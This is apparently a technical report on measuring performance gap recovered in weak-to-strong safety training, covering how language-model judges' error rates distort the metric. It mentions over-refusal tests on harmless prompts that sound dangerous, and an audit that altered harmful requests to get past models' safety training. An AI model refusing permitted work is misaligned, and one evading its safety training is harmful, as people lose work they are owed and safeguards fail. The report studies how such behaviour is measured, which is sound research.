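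PGR also depends on how researchers turn ratings into a score. The paper calls a continuation toxic if its rating is at least 0.5, but it calculates PGR from average ratings. The full results it prints for two prompts show how much this choice can matter. The supervisor's continuations were rated 0.505 and 0.493, the student's 0.455 and 0.304, and the ceiling model's 0.014 and 0.082.

| Score | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
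|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.499 | 0.380 | 0.048 | 0.26 |
| Share rated toxic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The student closed about a quarter of the gap when measured by average rating, but it matched the ceiling model when measured by the share of toxic continuations. Both rows use the same ratings from the same judge. Two prompts are too few to tell which figure is closer to the result for the full test set.

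The student's two continuations are also mostly nonsense. Both contain the words "i am a black knight in the face of", although one prompt is about virtual reality and the other about corruption in Greece. Perspective API rated both as less toxic than the supervisor's text. The supervisor's continuations are also barely coherent, so the experiment measures a reduction in toxicity among models that wrote poorly, and it can't show whether a student learned to say something acceptable instead.

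### Several verdicts on the same replies

Ye and colleagues also print each model's reply to a prompt from the safety data about how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. The supervisor wrote "I'm grateful for my parents" and added that they had helped it pursue its dreams. The student wrote "I don't need to thank anyone" and said this was because it had fought for everything itself. The ceiling model wrote "I apologize, but I cannot respond to that prompt" and said the prompt might be unsafe or inappropriate.

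The next table shows how five possible judges would score these replies. The last column gives the PGR if every test prompt had the same result.

| Judge | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "I cannot" or "I apologize" | Reject | Reject | Accept | 0 |
| The same search with "I don't" added | Reject | Accept | Accept | 1 |
| Harm judge that accepts anything safe | Accept | Accept | Accept | Undefined |
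| Policy that requires a sensible refusal | Reject | Reject | Accept | 0 |
| Policy that permits the request | Reject | Reject | Reject | Undefined |

The first search gives the same verdicts as the policy that requires a refusal, but only because the two irrelevant replies happen to contain none of its phrases. Adding one more phrase to the search changes the student's result from no recovery to full recovery. The harm judge's scores show no gap, since remarks about parents and self-reliance are harmless. Under a policy that allows adult websites, the ceiling model's refusal would be an error.

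Ye and colleagues say that the supervisor and the student failed to identify the unsafe prompt and responded to it. This fairly describes a classification error, but neither model gave the user anything that would help build the website. Labeling these replies as compliance would overstate the danger, though a refusal label would overstate what the models had learned.

A keyword search can also miss a safe reply that contains no stock refusal phrase. In an example from Lyu and colleagues' study, the prompt asks for the meanest thing a person could say to hurt someone. A student with ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning replied "You are worthless." The student trained with the study's new method explained that such language can cause depression and anxiety, and encouraged respect and kindness. Neither reply contains "I cannot" or "I apologize", so the search would count neither as a refusal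 and find no difference between the two students. A harm judge would probably rate the first reply harmful and the second safe.

The keyword search finds a difference for the adult-video prompt but not the insult prompt, and the harm judge does the reverse. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so either could give the higher PGR, depending on how many replies of each kind the test produces.

### Replacing one reward model with another

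Tao and Li's study comes closer to a full weak-to-strong experiment on chatbot behavior. Tao and Li trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on human preferences between pairs of replies. This weak supervisor then labeled one reply in each new pair as better, and a larger student model was trained on those labels. For the ceiling model, Tao and Li trained another copy of the larger model on human choices between the same replies. Both larger models then wrote replies to test prompts.

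A reward model, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on preference data, graded these replies. Tao and Li call its output the "gold reward", but in this report's terms the model is a judge and its scores are not trusted labels. Tao and Li repeated the experiment with two other small supervisors.

| Source of training preferences | OPT-1.3B's average reward | Mistral-7B's average reward |
|---|---|---|
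| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| People (ceiling model) | 4.63 | 7.19 |

In five of the six comparisons, the student beat the ceiling model. An exact PGR would also require a score for replies from the weak supervisor, which the printed results don't include. If that score is w, then for OPT-1.3B with OPT-125M as its supervisor:

PGR = (4.84 − w) / (4.63 − w) = 1 + 0.21 / (4.63 − w)

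PGR is above 1 for any value of the missing score, w, below 4.63. It would be 1.08 if w were 2 and 1.33 if w were 4.

However, this lead may be due to chance. Tao and Li repeated the comparison with five other random splits of the training data, and the student averaged 4.81 and the ceiling model 4.67. They report variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, which is larger than the difference itself. The lead is larger for Mistral-7B, at 0.71, but Tao and Li did the repeated runs only for OPT-1.3B.

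Tao and Li graded the replies again with two other reward models, and weak supervision still did better than human labels. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one reward model produced the result, but the three judges aren't very independent, because two are versions of Mistral-7B and all three were trained to predict preferences. The new scores appear only in charts, so it is hard to calculate how much the lead changed.

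Changing the type of judge made more difference. Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare the replies of five students with those of their ceiling models on 100 prompts. The students won about half the time, whereas the reward models had scored them ahead of the ceiling models. A 50% win rate on 100 prompts has a standard error of about five percentage points, so either side could still have a small lead. PGR would be about 1 based on GPT-4's judgments and somewhat higher based on the reward models' scores.

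Both results are far above the PGR of about 0.1 that Burns and colleagues found for reward modeling, where they scored models on recorded human preferences. Tao and Li argue that human preferences are noisy and that accuracy on them is therefore "a questionable metric". The studies also differ in models, data and training methods, so the higher PGR can't be attributed to the metric alone.

The argument about noisy labels has some support. OPT-125M's choices matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, yet the student trained on them did about as well as the ceiling model. Tao and Li made a second set of labels by reversing human choices at random until only 60.6% matched the originals, and the student trained on those scored only 3.91. OPT-125M's departures from the human labels therefore did much less damage than random errors. The reward model's scores suggest this is because most of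 the departures involved replies of similar quality. On those pairs, OPT-125M's choice scored higher than the human choice 44.3% of the time.

Tao and Li take this as evidence that the weak model sometimes judges better than people do, but the weak model and the reward model may instead share preferences that people don't. When one user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits, people preferred a reply that asked the user to clarify the question, while OPT-125M and the reward model both favored one that named kale and broccoli. The direct answer looks better, but the reward model's scores can't establish whether people or OPT-125M chose correctly in general, because the reward model's own reliability is also in doubt. GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent too. When Tao and Li asked it about the same pair ten times, its most common answer accounted for 84% of its verdicts on pairs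 where OPT-125M and people agreed, and 66% where they disagreed. Random guessing would give a figure somewhat above 50%.

For refusal behavior, the study's biggest limitation is that it scores helpfulness and harmlessness with a single reward. A student's average reward could rise because it gives fuller answers to ordinary questions, even if it becomes slightly worse at declining harmful ones. The disagreements printed in the study are about vegetables, pacemakers, ladybugs, power grids and snorkeling, and none of them calls for a refusal.

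### Three judges for one student

Lyu and colleagues scored harmlessness separately and used three kinds of judge. Their method, MACPO, changes the usual design by letting the weak supervisors and the student teach each other:

1. Three weak supervisors learn from trusted replies, and the student learns from a supervisor's replies to new questions.
2. The researchers also train "negative" copies of the models on bad replies.
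3. The supervisors answer each question again, and the student's training uses the answer that the student finds least surprising. The training makes this answer more likely and a bad answer from the student's negative copy less likely.
4. The supervisors then train on the student's answers in the same way, and the cycle repeats.

The study doesn't include a ceiling model, so PGR can't be calculated from its results. Even with a ceiling model, the researchers would have to choose which version of the supervisors to use for the weak score, because the supervisors improve every round.

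One result indicates the sign of PGR for ordinary weak-to-strong training on helpfulness. On 100 questions, the student's replies averaged 37.96 out of 100 under the reward model, while the three supervisors' averages were between 42.31 and 42.94. The student's average is close to the 38.30 that Lyu and colleagues report for plain fine-tuning on the full helpfulness test, so its replies probably come from the start of the process. If so, the student scored below its supervisors after ordinary weak-to-strong training, and PGR would be negative as long as a ceiling model would have scored above them.

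*Aligner* (2024) is another study that uses a small model to improve a larger one and reports gains that can't be converted into PGR. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to correct other models' replies without changing those models. It reports that harmlessness improved by an average of 23.8% across 11 models, and by 26.9% for GPT-4, but these percentages are relative to the original replies and don't show how much improvement was possible.

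MACPO's three judges were a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters, GPT-4 and people with undergraduate degrees. The reward model scored each method's replies separately. GPT-4 and the human raters compared MACPO's reply with another method's reply to the same prompt, for 100 prompts from each dataset. The table below shows MACPO's wins minus its losses. RLCD and Self-rewarding train a model on preferences between its own replies, and Confident loss adapts Burns and colleagues' best method.

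| MACPO compared with | Dataset | Lead in reward score | GPT-4's net margin | People's net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | HH-Harmless | 11.0 | +44 | +27 |
| RLCD | PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.7 | +59 | +75 |
| Self-rewarding | HH-Harmless | 12.5 | +60 | +47 |
| Self-rewarding | PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.1 | +26 | +40 |
| Confident loss | HH-Harmless | 11.0 | +73 | +55 |
| Confident loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | 12.7 | +73 | +89 |

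All three judges ranked MACPO first every time, which is good evidence that it beat these methods, but the size of its lead varied by judge. Its margin was 13 to 18 points smaller with human judges than with GPT-4 on HH-Harmless, and 14 to 16 points larger on PKU-SafeRLHF.

These differences nearly disappear when Lyu and colleagues average the margins over three datasets, the third of which tests helpfulness. The average margin against RLCD is 52.3 according to GPT-4 and 54.7 according to people, a gap of 2.4 points. The gap is 1.0 point for Self-rewarding and 0.7 for Confident loss. From the averages alone, GPT-4 would look like an excellent substitute for human raters.

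Some of the disagreement could be chance. With 100 prompts, each of the two margins against RLCD on HH-Harmless has a standard error of about 8 points. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, a 17-point difference between the margins would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The same pattern appears against all three methods, which makes chance less likely, but this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would provide because every comparison involves MACPO's replies.

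The judges also disagree about how the other methods rank. On HH-Harmless, the reward model gave Confident loss 59.29, RLCD 59.23 and Self-rewarding 57.77, so Confident loss came closest to MACPO. GPT-4 and the human raters both gave MACPO its largest margin against Confident loss and its smallest against RLCD. The reward model's ordering of Confident loss and RLCD may mean little, since their scores are almost equal. But the human raters' margin for MACPO was 28 points larger against Confident loss than against RLCD, a difference the reward scores don't reflect.

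A net margin also can't replace the acceptable-response rate, because one reply can win when both are acceptable or when neither is. For the prompt about the meanest thing to say, the student trained with confident loss wrote "You are worthless and no one will ever love you." The plainly fine-tuned student stopped after the first three words. A rater might prefer the shorter insult, but both would violate a policy against abuse. To calculate PGR, researchers would need to judge whether each reply is acceptable on its own, including replies from a supervisor and a ceiling model.

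The human ratings weren't fully independent of the automatic ones. Lyu and colleagues used the reward model to choose which version of MACPO and of the self-training methods GPT-4 would grade, then used the automatic results to choose which competing methods people would see. If the reward model wrongly gave a low score to a good version of a competing method, neither GPT-4 nor the human raters could have corrected the error.

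GPT-4 and the human raters also had different instructions. GPT-4 had to score harmlessness from 1 to 10 without a definition, while the raters' instructions explained that a harmless model should refuse harmful requests and offer "safe and neutral responses" instead. A person following that definition might prefer a polite refusal to an irrelevant but inoffensive reply, while GPT-4 could reasonably score them equally. GPT-4 also saw every pair of replies twice, once in each order, and Lyu and colleagues counted a split decision as a tie.

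Neither difference obviously explains why human raters gave MACPO a smaller lead than GPT-4 did on HH-Harmless but a larger one on PKU-SafeRLHF. Lyu and colleagues treat human judgments as the gold standard. If the human raters were right, no single correction to GPT-4's margins would make them accurate on both datasets.

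## When judge errors cancel out of recovered performance and when they do not

A judge can make many mistakes without changing PGR, as long as it makes them at the same rates on responses from the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. But if the rates differ by a few percentage points, PGR can change a great deal. Both results follow from a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

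### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let p be the chance that the judge accepts an acceptable response, and q the chance that it rejects an unacceptable one. Medical statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses the same letters and lets both values depend on which model wrote the responses.

If a share b of a model's responses is acceptable, the judge accepts a fraction p of those. It also wrongly accepts a fraction 1 − q of the rest. The measured rate, m, is the sum:

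m = pb + (1 − q)(1 − b) = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for disease testing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. The PGR derivations below are this report's own, and their numbers are invented.

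Youden's J, defined as p + q − 1, measures how well the judge separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 accepts both kinds equally often, so the measured rate does not depend on the true rate.

### Why shared error rates cancel

Suppose p and q are the same for all three models. Subtracting one measured rate from another then removes the constant 1 − q:

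student m − weak m = J × (student b − weak b)

ceiling m − weak m = J × (ceiling b − weak b)

PGR is the upper difference divided by the lower one, so J cancels and leaves the true PGR. This requires only that J is not 0 and that there is a real gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. The result holds even for a judge with a negative J, which would rank the three models backwards.

For example, if the true rates are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and the judge has p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, then m = 0.2 + 0.7b.

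| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, b | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Measured rate, m | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.5 |

The three measured rates are off by +2, −1 and −4 percentage points. The sign changes because, as Lee and colleagues show, an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. For this judge, the crossover is at two thirds. The student's measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 7 and the full measured gap from 20 to 14. PGR stays at 0.5 because both shrink by the same factor.

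Judge errors don't cancel out of other ways of reporting an improvement. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, reanalyzed a trial in which a questionnaire classified 48% of men on sildenafil and 14% of men on placebo as having normal function. Correcting for the questionnaire's error rates, which they assumed were the same in both groups, raised the difference between the two rates from 0.34 to 0.41 and their ratio from 3.5 to 18.8. Shared judge errors would also distort a claim that a student is "20% more harmless" than its supervisor, because that claim is a ratio too.

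### What happens when one error rate differs

Now suppose the judge grades some models' responses less accurately than others, while the true rates stay at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, except where the table lists other values.

| Change in the judge's error rates | Weak m | Student m | Ceiling m | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| p = 0.8 for the student | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 |
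| q = 0.6 for the student | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| p = 0.8 for the ceiling model | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| p = 0.8 for the weak supervisor and the student | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

A student that recovered half the gap can appear to have recovered none, nearly all or more than all of it. The last row could arise if the student picks up its supervisor's phrasing and the judge often wrongly rejects that phrasing.

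When only the student's error rates differ, the error in PGR is

[Δp × b − Δq × (1 − b)] / (J × G)

Here Δp is the difference between the student's p and that of the other two models, Δq is the same difference for q, b is the student's true rate, and G is the true gap between supervisor and ceiling. In the example, each percentage point of p changes PGR by 0.05. If the gap were 4 points instead of 20, with the student still halfway across it, each point would change PGR by 0.22.

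Studies most often report a judge's agreement with human labels, which doesn't reveal the problem. In the second and third rows, the judge's verdicts on the student's responses are correct 80% and 81% of the time, yet PGR is 0 in one and 0.93 in the other. False rejections lower the student's score and false acceptances raise it, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between them. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that a judge that agrees with the true labels at a rate r can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. A judge with 90% agreement could therefore reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by almost 20 points.

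Crayton (2026) measured such a distortion in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received a follow-up prompt, and an automatic scorer checked whether they made unsupported claims. On 300 matched cases, the scorer flagged unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often after a prompt that expressed certainty about the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With a separate language-model rater, the difference was only 2.3 points. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points relative to that rater (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though its overall F1 score against the rater in a balanced sample was 0.916.

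In the example above, a 7-point error in the student's measured rate is enough to reduce PGR from 0.5 to 0. Crayton's result is limited evidence about judge error. The reference rater was a language model, although another language model also measured the difference as 2.3 points. The scorer's false-positive rates varied from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, but each rate came from fewer than 40 responses, and a statistical test couldn't rule out equal rates.

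Differential error can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges assessed two models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge Mistral Large scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%, largely because it accepted Qwen's correct answers more often than Gemma's. In law, the same judge approved 72% and 70% of the models' answers when only 33% and 31% were correct. The measured difference of 2.5 points was close to the true 2.6 only because two large errors offset each other. An accurate difference on one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge treats two models alike.

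### How one judge can have several error rates

p and q can differ even if the judge doesn't recognize or favor a particular model. Medical researchers call a similar problem the spectrum effect, which *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes as variation in a test's performance between settings. The same test's sensitivity and specificity can change when doctors use it on a different population.

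Suppose a judge accepts 95% of acceptable refusals that use a stock phrase and 75% of those that only explain the danger, whichever model wrote them. If three quarters of a model's acceptable responses use the stock phrase, its p is 0.90. If only one quarter do, its p is 0.80. A student that writes more explanations than the other two models would have the error rates in the second row of the table and a PGR of 0.

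Mixing harmful and harmless prompts can cause the same trouble. In the earlier example with 100 prompts of each type, the student gained 20 points on harmful prompts and lost 30 on harmless ones, against gaps of 30 and 5, for a combined PGR of −0.29. Suppose the judge has a J of 0.9 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, the same for all three models. The combined PGR becomes

(0.9 × 20 − 0.5 × 30) / (0.9 × 30 + 0.5 × 5) = 0.10

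The judge's errors cancel within each type of prompt but not when the two types are combined. They shrink the measured loss on harmless prompts more than the measured gain on harmful ones, so the combined result shows recovery when the true result is damage.

### The cost in noise

Shared errors don't change the expected result, but they make the estimate less precise. These errors shrink the gap from 20 points to 14, while random variation in the measured rates hardly changes, so the variation is larger relative to the gap.

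The delta method gives an approximate standard error by treating PGR as a straight-line function of the three rates near their measured values. If researchers sample n responses separately from each model, each rate has variance V = m(1 − m)/n, and

standard error ≈ √(student V + PGR² × ceiling V + (1 − PGR)² × weak V) / (ceiling m − weak m)

With 500 responses per model, this is about 0.12 with true labels (using b in place of m) and 0.18 with the judge. The judge would have to grade about 1,050 responses per model, or 2.1 times as many, to match the precision of 500 true labels. Fiedler finds that a judge with shared error rates inflates the variance of a comparison between two models by a similar factor, 1/J², which is about 2 here.

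Testing all three models on the same prompts can reduce the noise, because prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the others. If the verdicts on any two models had a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the judge's standard error would fall from 0.18 to about 0.13. Fiedler recommends keeping verdicts on the same prompt paired when calculating uncertainty.

None of these figures includes variation between training runs, which can matter even when the labels are stored. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 on a classification task and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty grows nearly fivefold because calculating PGR involves dividing by the gap between the supervisor's and the ceiling model's scores, which is about 0.21. The paper's figures are consistent with treating those two scores as exact,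 so the full uncertainty in PGR could be larger.

Larger samples reduce noise but not differential error. If the judge has p = 0.8 for the student, grading a million responses would produce a very narrow interval around 0.

### Small gaps and Fieller intervals

The denominator of PGR is an estimate, and dividing by it makes PGR unreliable when it might be close to zero. Suppose the true rates are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, so PGR is still 0.5, and the same judge grades 500 responses per model. The measured denominator would average 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 3. The ceiling model would appear to do worse than its supervisor in almost one experiment in five.

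A Fieller interval avoids the division. For each candidate value R, it starts from the fact that if R were the true PGR, then

(student m − weak m) − R × (ceiling m − weak m)

would be zero apart from sampling error. The interval contains every R for which this quantity is close enough to zero, usually within 1.96 standard errors. The next table compares it with the delta method, for expected results from 500 separately sampled responses per model.

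| True rates and scoring | Standard error of PGR | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 with true labels | 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.74 | 0.24 to 0.75 |
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 with the judge | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.10 to 0.87 |
| 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 with the judge | 0.94 | −1.35 to 2.35 | Every possible value |

The methods nearly agree when the gap is large. In the last row, the Fieller interval includes every value, which is correct because the data can't establish whether there is a gap to recover. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the interval is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. At the rates measured in the last row, reaching significance would take about 2,300 responses per model.

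Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives finite confidence limits for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio on many resamples of the data, both always give finite limits. Simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) show that delta-method intervals can miss the true ratio too often, even in fairly large samples, if the denominator is near zero. The ordinary bootstrap reached its stated level at smaller sample sizes. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) recommends a bias-corrected delta method because it is simple. That seems reasonable for PGR once the gap is several times its standard error.

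Averaging PGRs from many datasets isn't a reliable fix for small gaps. As Franz notes, a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no finite average or variance, so one dataset with a tiny measured gap can dominate the average.

Sometimes researchers only need to know whether PGR exceeds a threshold. Drug trials face this question when they compare a new treatment with an established one and a placebo, which correspond to the student, the ceiling model and the weak supervisor. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, test whether the new treatment retains at least a fraction θ of the established treatment's benefit by checking whether

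student rate − θ × ceiling rate − (1 − θ) × weak rate

is above zero. The test assumes that the trial has already shown the established treatment to be better than the placebo. With shared error rates, the judge multiplies this whole expression by J, so the test stays valid but loses power.

In the main example with 500 responses per model, the judge's expected results would support a claim that the student recovered some of the gap (2.3 standard errors above zero), but not that it recovered more than a fifth (1.5 standard errors, where a one-sided 5% test requires 1.64). True labels would support both claims.

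### Bounds when p and q are only partly known

Researchers may know a judge's approximate accuracy but not its exact error rates for each model. Suppose p is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q is between 0.75 and 0.85. If p and q are the same for all three models, this uncertainty doesn't affect PGR, and measured rates of 0.62, 0.69 and 0.76 still give a PGR of exactly 0.5.

If p and q can take different values within those ranges for each model, the same measurements are compatible with a wide range of true rates. Solving the measured-rate formula for b gives

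b = (m + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

This is lowest when p = 0.95 and q = 0.75, and highest when p = 0.85 and q = 0.85.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Lowest possible true rate | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.729 |
| Highest possible true rate | 0.671 | 0.771 | 0.871 |

PGR is lowest when the supervisor has its highest rate and the other two have their lowest. It is then (0.629 − 0.671) / (0.729 − 0.671), or −0.75 using unrounded rates. If the student has its highest rate instead, PGR is 1.75. Given these measurements, PGR could therefore be anywhere from −0.75 to 1.75, even if the researchers graded enough responses to make sampling error negligible.

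If p is known to lie between 0.89 and 0.91 and q between 0.79 and 0.81 for each model, the possible values of PGR run from 0.36 to 0.64. Knowing p and q to within about one point is therefore enough for a rough estimate of PGR, but knowing them only to within five points is not enough to establish even its sign.

Crayton found a similar problem. If each prompt's rate of unsupported claims could be wrong by up to five percentage points, only one of three differences between prompts kept its sign. The five-point figure was illustrative, but it was close to the 4.75% of cases on which the two language-model raters disagreed.

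The ranges need to be based on evidence. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculate ranges for a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, and warn that ranges too narrow to contain the true values introduce bias. A nonsignificant difference between a judge's error rates on two models isn't enough to treat those rates as equal. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the data couldn't rule out equal values of J for the two models, yet both judges' scores showed a significant difference in accuracy when the models were almost exactly tied.

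### Graded scores and win rates

PGR also stays the same under any linear rescaling of the scores, such as converting a 1-to-10 scale to percentages. If researchers multiply every score by the same number and add a constant, the constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division.

A nonlinear rescaling changes PGR. For example, rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 give a PGR of 0.5, but converting them to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4 gives 0.33. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR by excess risk, a model's loss beyond the lowest achievable, so the result depends on the choice of loss. PGR is the same as with accuracy if the loss is the share of wrong answers, but it can differ if the loss is the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities.

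The cancellation of judge errors depends on having only two true outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable. The judge gives each outcome some average score (1 − q for acceptable and p for unacceptable, if the judge only accepts or rejects), and a straight line can always pass through two points. With three or more true grades, the judge's average scores may follow a curve, in which case the errors may not cancel.

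Suppose a policy gives 0 points to a harmful response, 1 to a safe but vague one and 2 to a safe and helpful one.

| | Harmful | Vague | Helpful | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Student | 10% | 70% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Ceiling model | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.4 |

The true PGR is 0.5. A judge whose scores average 0 for harmful responses, 1.8 for vague ones and 2 for helpful ones barely distinguishes vague from helpful, and its scores give a PGR of 0.90. A judge with averages of 0, 0.2 and 2 barely distinguishes harmful from vague, and its scores give a PGR of 0.10. Each judge applies the same averages to all three models. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how the judge scores each true grade. Lee and colleagues discuss extending their correction to more than two categories.

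A pairwise comparison has two outcomes, so the measured-rate formula applies to its win rate. Fiedler notes that a judge's win rate differs from the true human preference rate in the same way that m differs from b. If the judge's error rates are the same in all three models' comparisons, they cancel, but the result is a PGR for win rates, which depends on the opponent.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in quality. Suppose the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model have qualities of 0, 1 and 2 on this scale, so the student has recovered half the gap in quality. The table shows their win rates against two possible opponents, counting a match between equals as 50%.

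| Opponent | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model as good as the weak supervisor | 50% | 73% | 88% | 0.61 |
| A model as good as the ceiling model | 12% | 27% | 50% | 0.39 |

The judge makes no errors in either row. Studies that report PGR from win rates would therefore need to use the same opponent for all three models and name it.

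## How judge errors differ between the models being compared

Judge errors cancel out of PGR only if p and q are the same for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. Most studies report a single agreement rate for all responses together, which can't show whether p and q are the same for all three. The most useful evidence comes from studies that compare other sets of models, such as models of different sizes or versions of one model trained in different ways, and report judge errors for each.

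### An audit of four models and four judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest of these checks, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used some requests as written and altered others to get around the models' safety training. Human labelers rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier built for HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the requests.

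To measure accuracy, the paper used a sample in which half of each model's responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. The averages for all four models appear only in charts. The paper describes responses from the smaller models as slightly harder to judge, and those from Qwen-3-32B as generally easier than those from Llama-3.1-8B.

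These results come from a filtered sample, so they don't show that the judges would get half of an ordinary test wrong. The labelers saw only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labeling the far more numerous unflagged responses would have cost too much. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

Suppose a model writes 950 acceptable responses and 50 harmful ones, and the first judge flags all 50 harmful responses and 50 of the acceptable ones. A second judge that correctly labels half of each flagged group is 50% accurate on the flagged responses. If it also accepts the other 900, it is 95% accurate on the full set, with p = 0.97 and q = 0.50. Testing the second judge only on flagged responses can therefore make p look much worse than it is, but it has little effect on q as long as the first judge misses few harmful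 responses.

The labelers rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless (the paper swaps the corresponding percentages), so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. One method of altering requests made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave even a rare false alarm many chances to occur. In the paper's opening example, this method seemed to produce harmful responses most often, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

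The next table extends the earlier example (true rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and a PGR of 0.5) to errors on any of the three models. Each cell gives the PGR after one error rate changes for one model.

| Change in the judge's errors | Weak supervisor only | Student only | Ceiling model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| More false rejections (p = 0.8) | 0.65 | 0 | 1.17 |
| More false acceptances (q = 0.6) | −0.17 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

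The audit suggests that the weak supervisor's responses may be the hardest to judge, because it is the smallest model in the experiment. Extra false rejections of its responses would make PGR too high, and extra false acceptances would make it too low. The student and the ceiling model start from the same pretrained model, so model size can't explain a difference in judge errors between them, but the responses they were trained on can.

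### Regrading the same training conditions

Kim and Kim provide a closer parallel because they trained the same pretrained models on three kinds of safety responses: an explanation alone, a stock refusal followed by an explanation, and the refusal alone. They used a prompted Llama-3.3-70B model to grade all three versions' responses to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, then repeated the grading with GPT-5.1.

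The main result, that the explanation-only version complied most often, held with either judge for all four pretrained models on both benchmarks, XSTest and OKTest. In seven of the eight comparisons, switching judges changed that version's lead over the one trained on refusals with explanations by three percentage points or less. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on OKTest, where the lead grew from 21 points to 35.

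PGR would have been less stable. To illustrate how the published compliance rates on OKTest would affect the ratio, suppose the weak supervisor is the version trained on refusals with explanations, the student is the refusal-only version and the ceiling model is the explanation-only version.

| Pretrained model | Llama judge: weak, student, ceiling | PGR | GPT-5.1: weak, student, ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
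| Llama-3.1-8B | 41%, 44%, 60% | 0.16 | 42%, 44%, 64% | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 55%, 53%, 77% | −0.09 | 53%, 59%, 78% | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51%, 56%, 69% | 0.28 | 51%, 56%, 66% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55%, 51%, 76% | −0.19 | 41%, 49%, 76% | 0.23 |

Changing the judge flips the sign of performance gap recovered (PGR) for two of the four models. PGR depends on both the large difference between the best version and the other two, which is robust to the choice of judge, and the small difference between those two, which is not.

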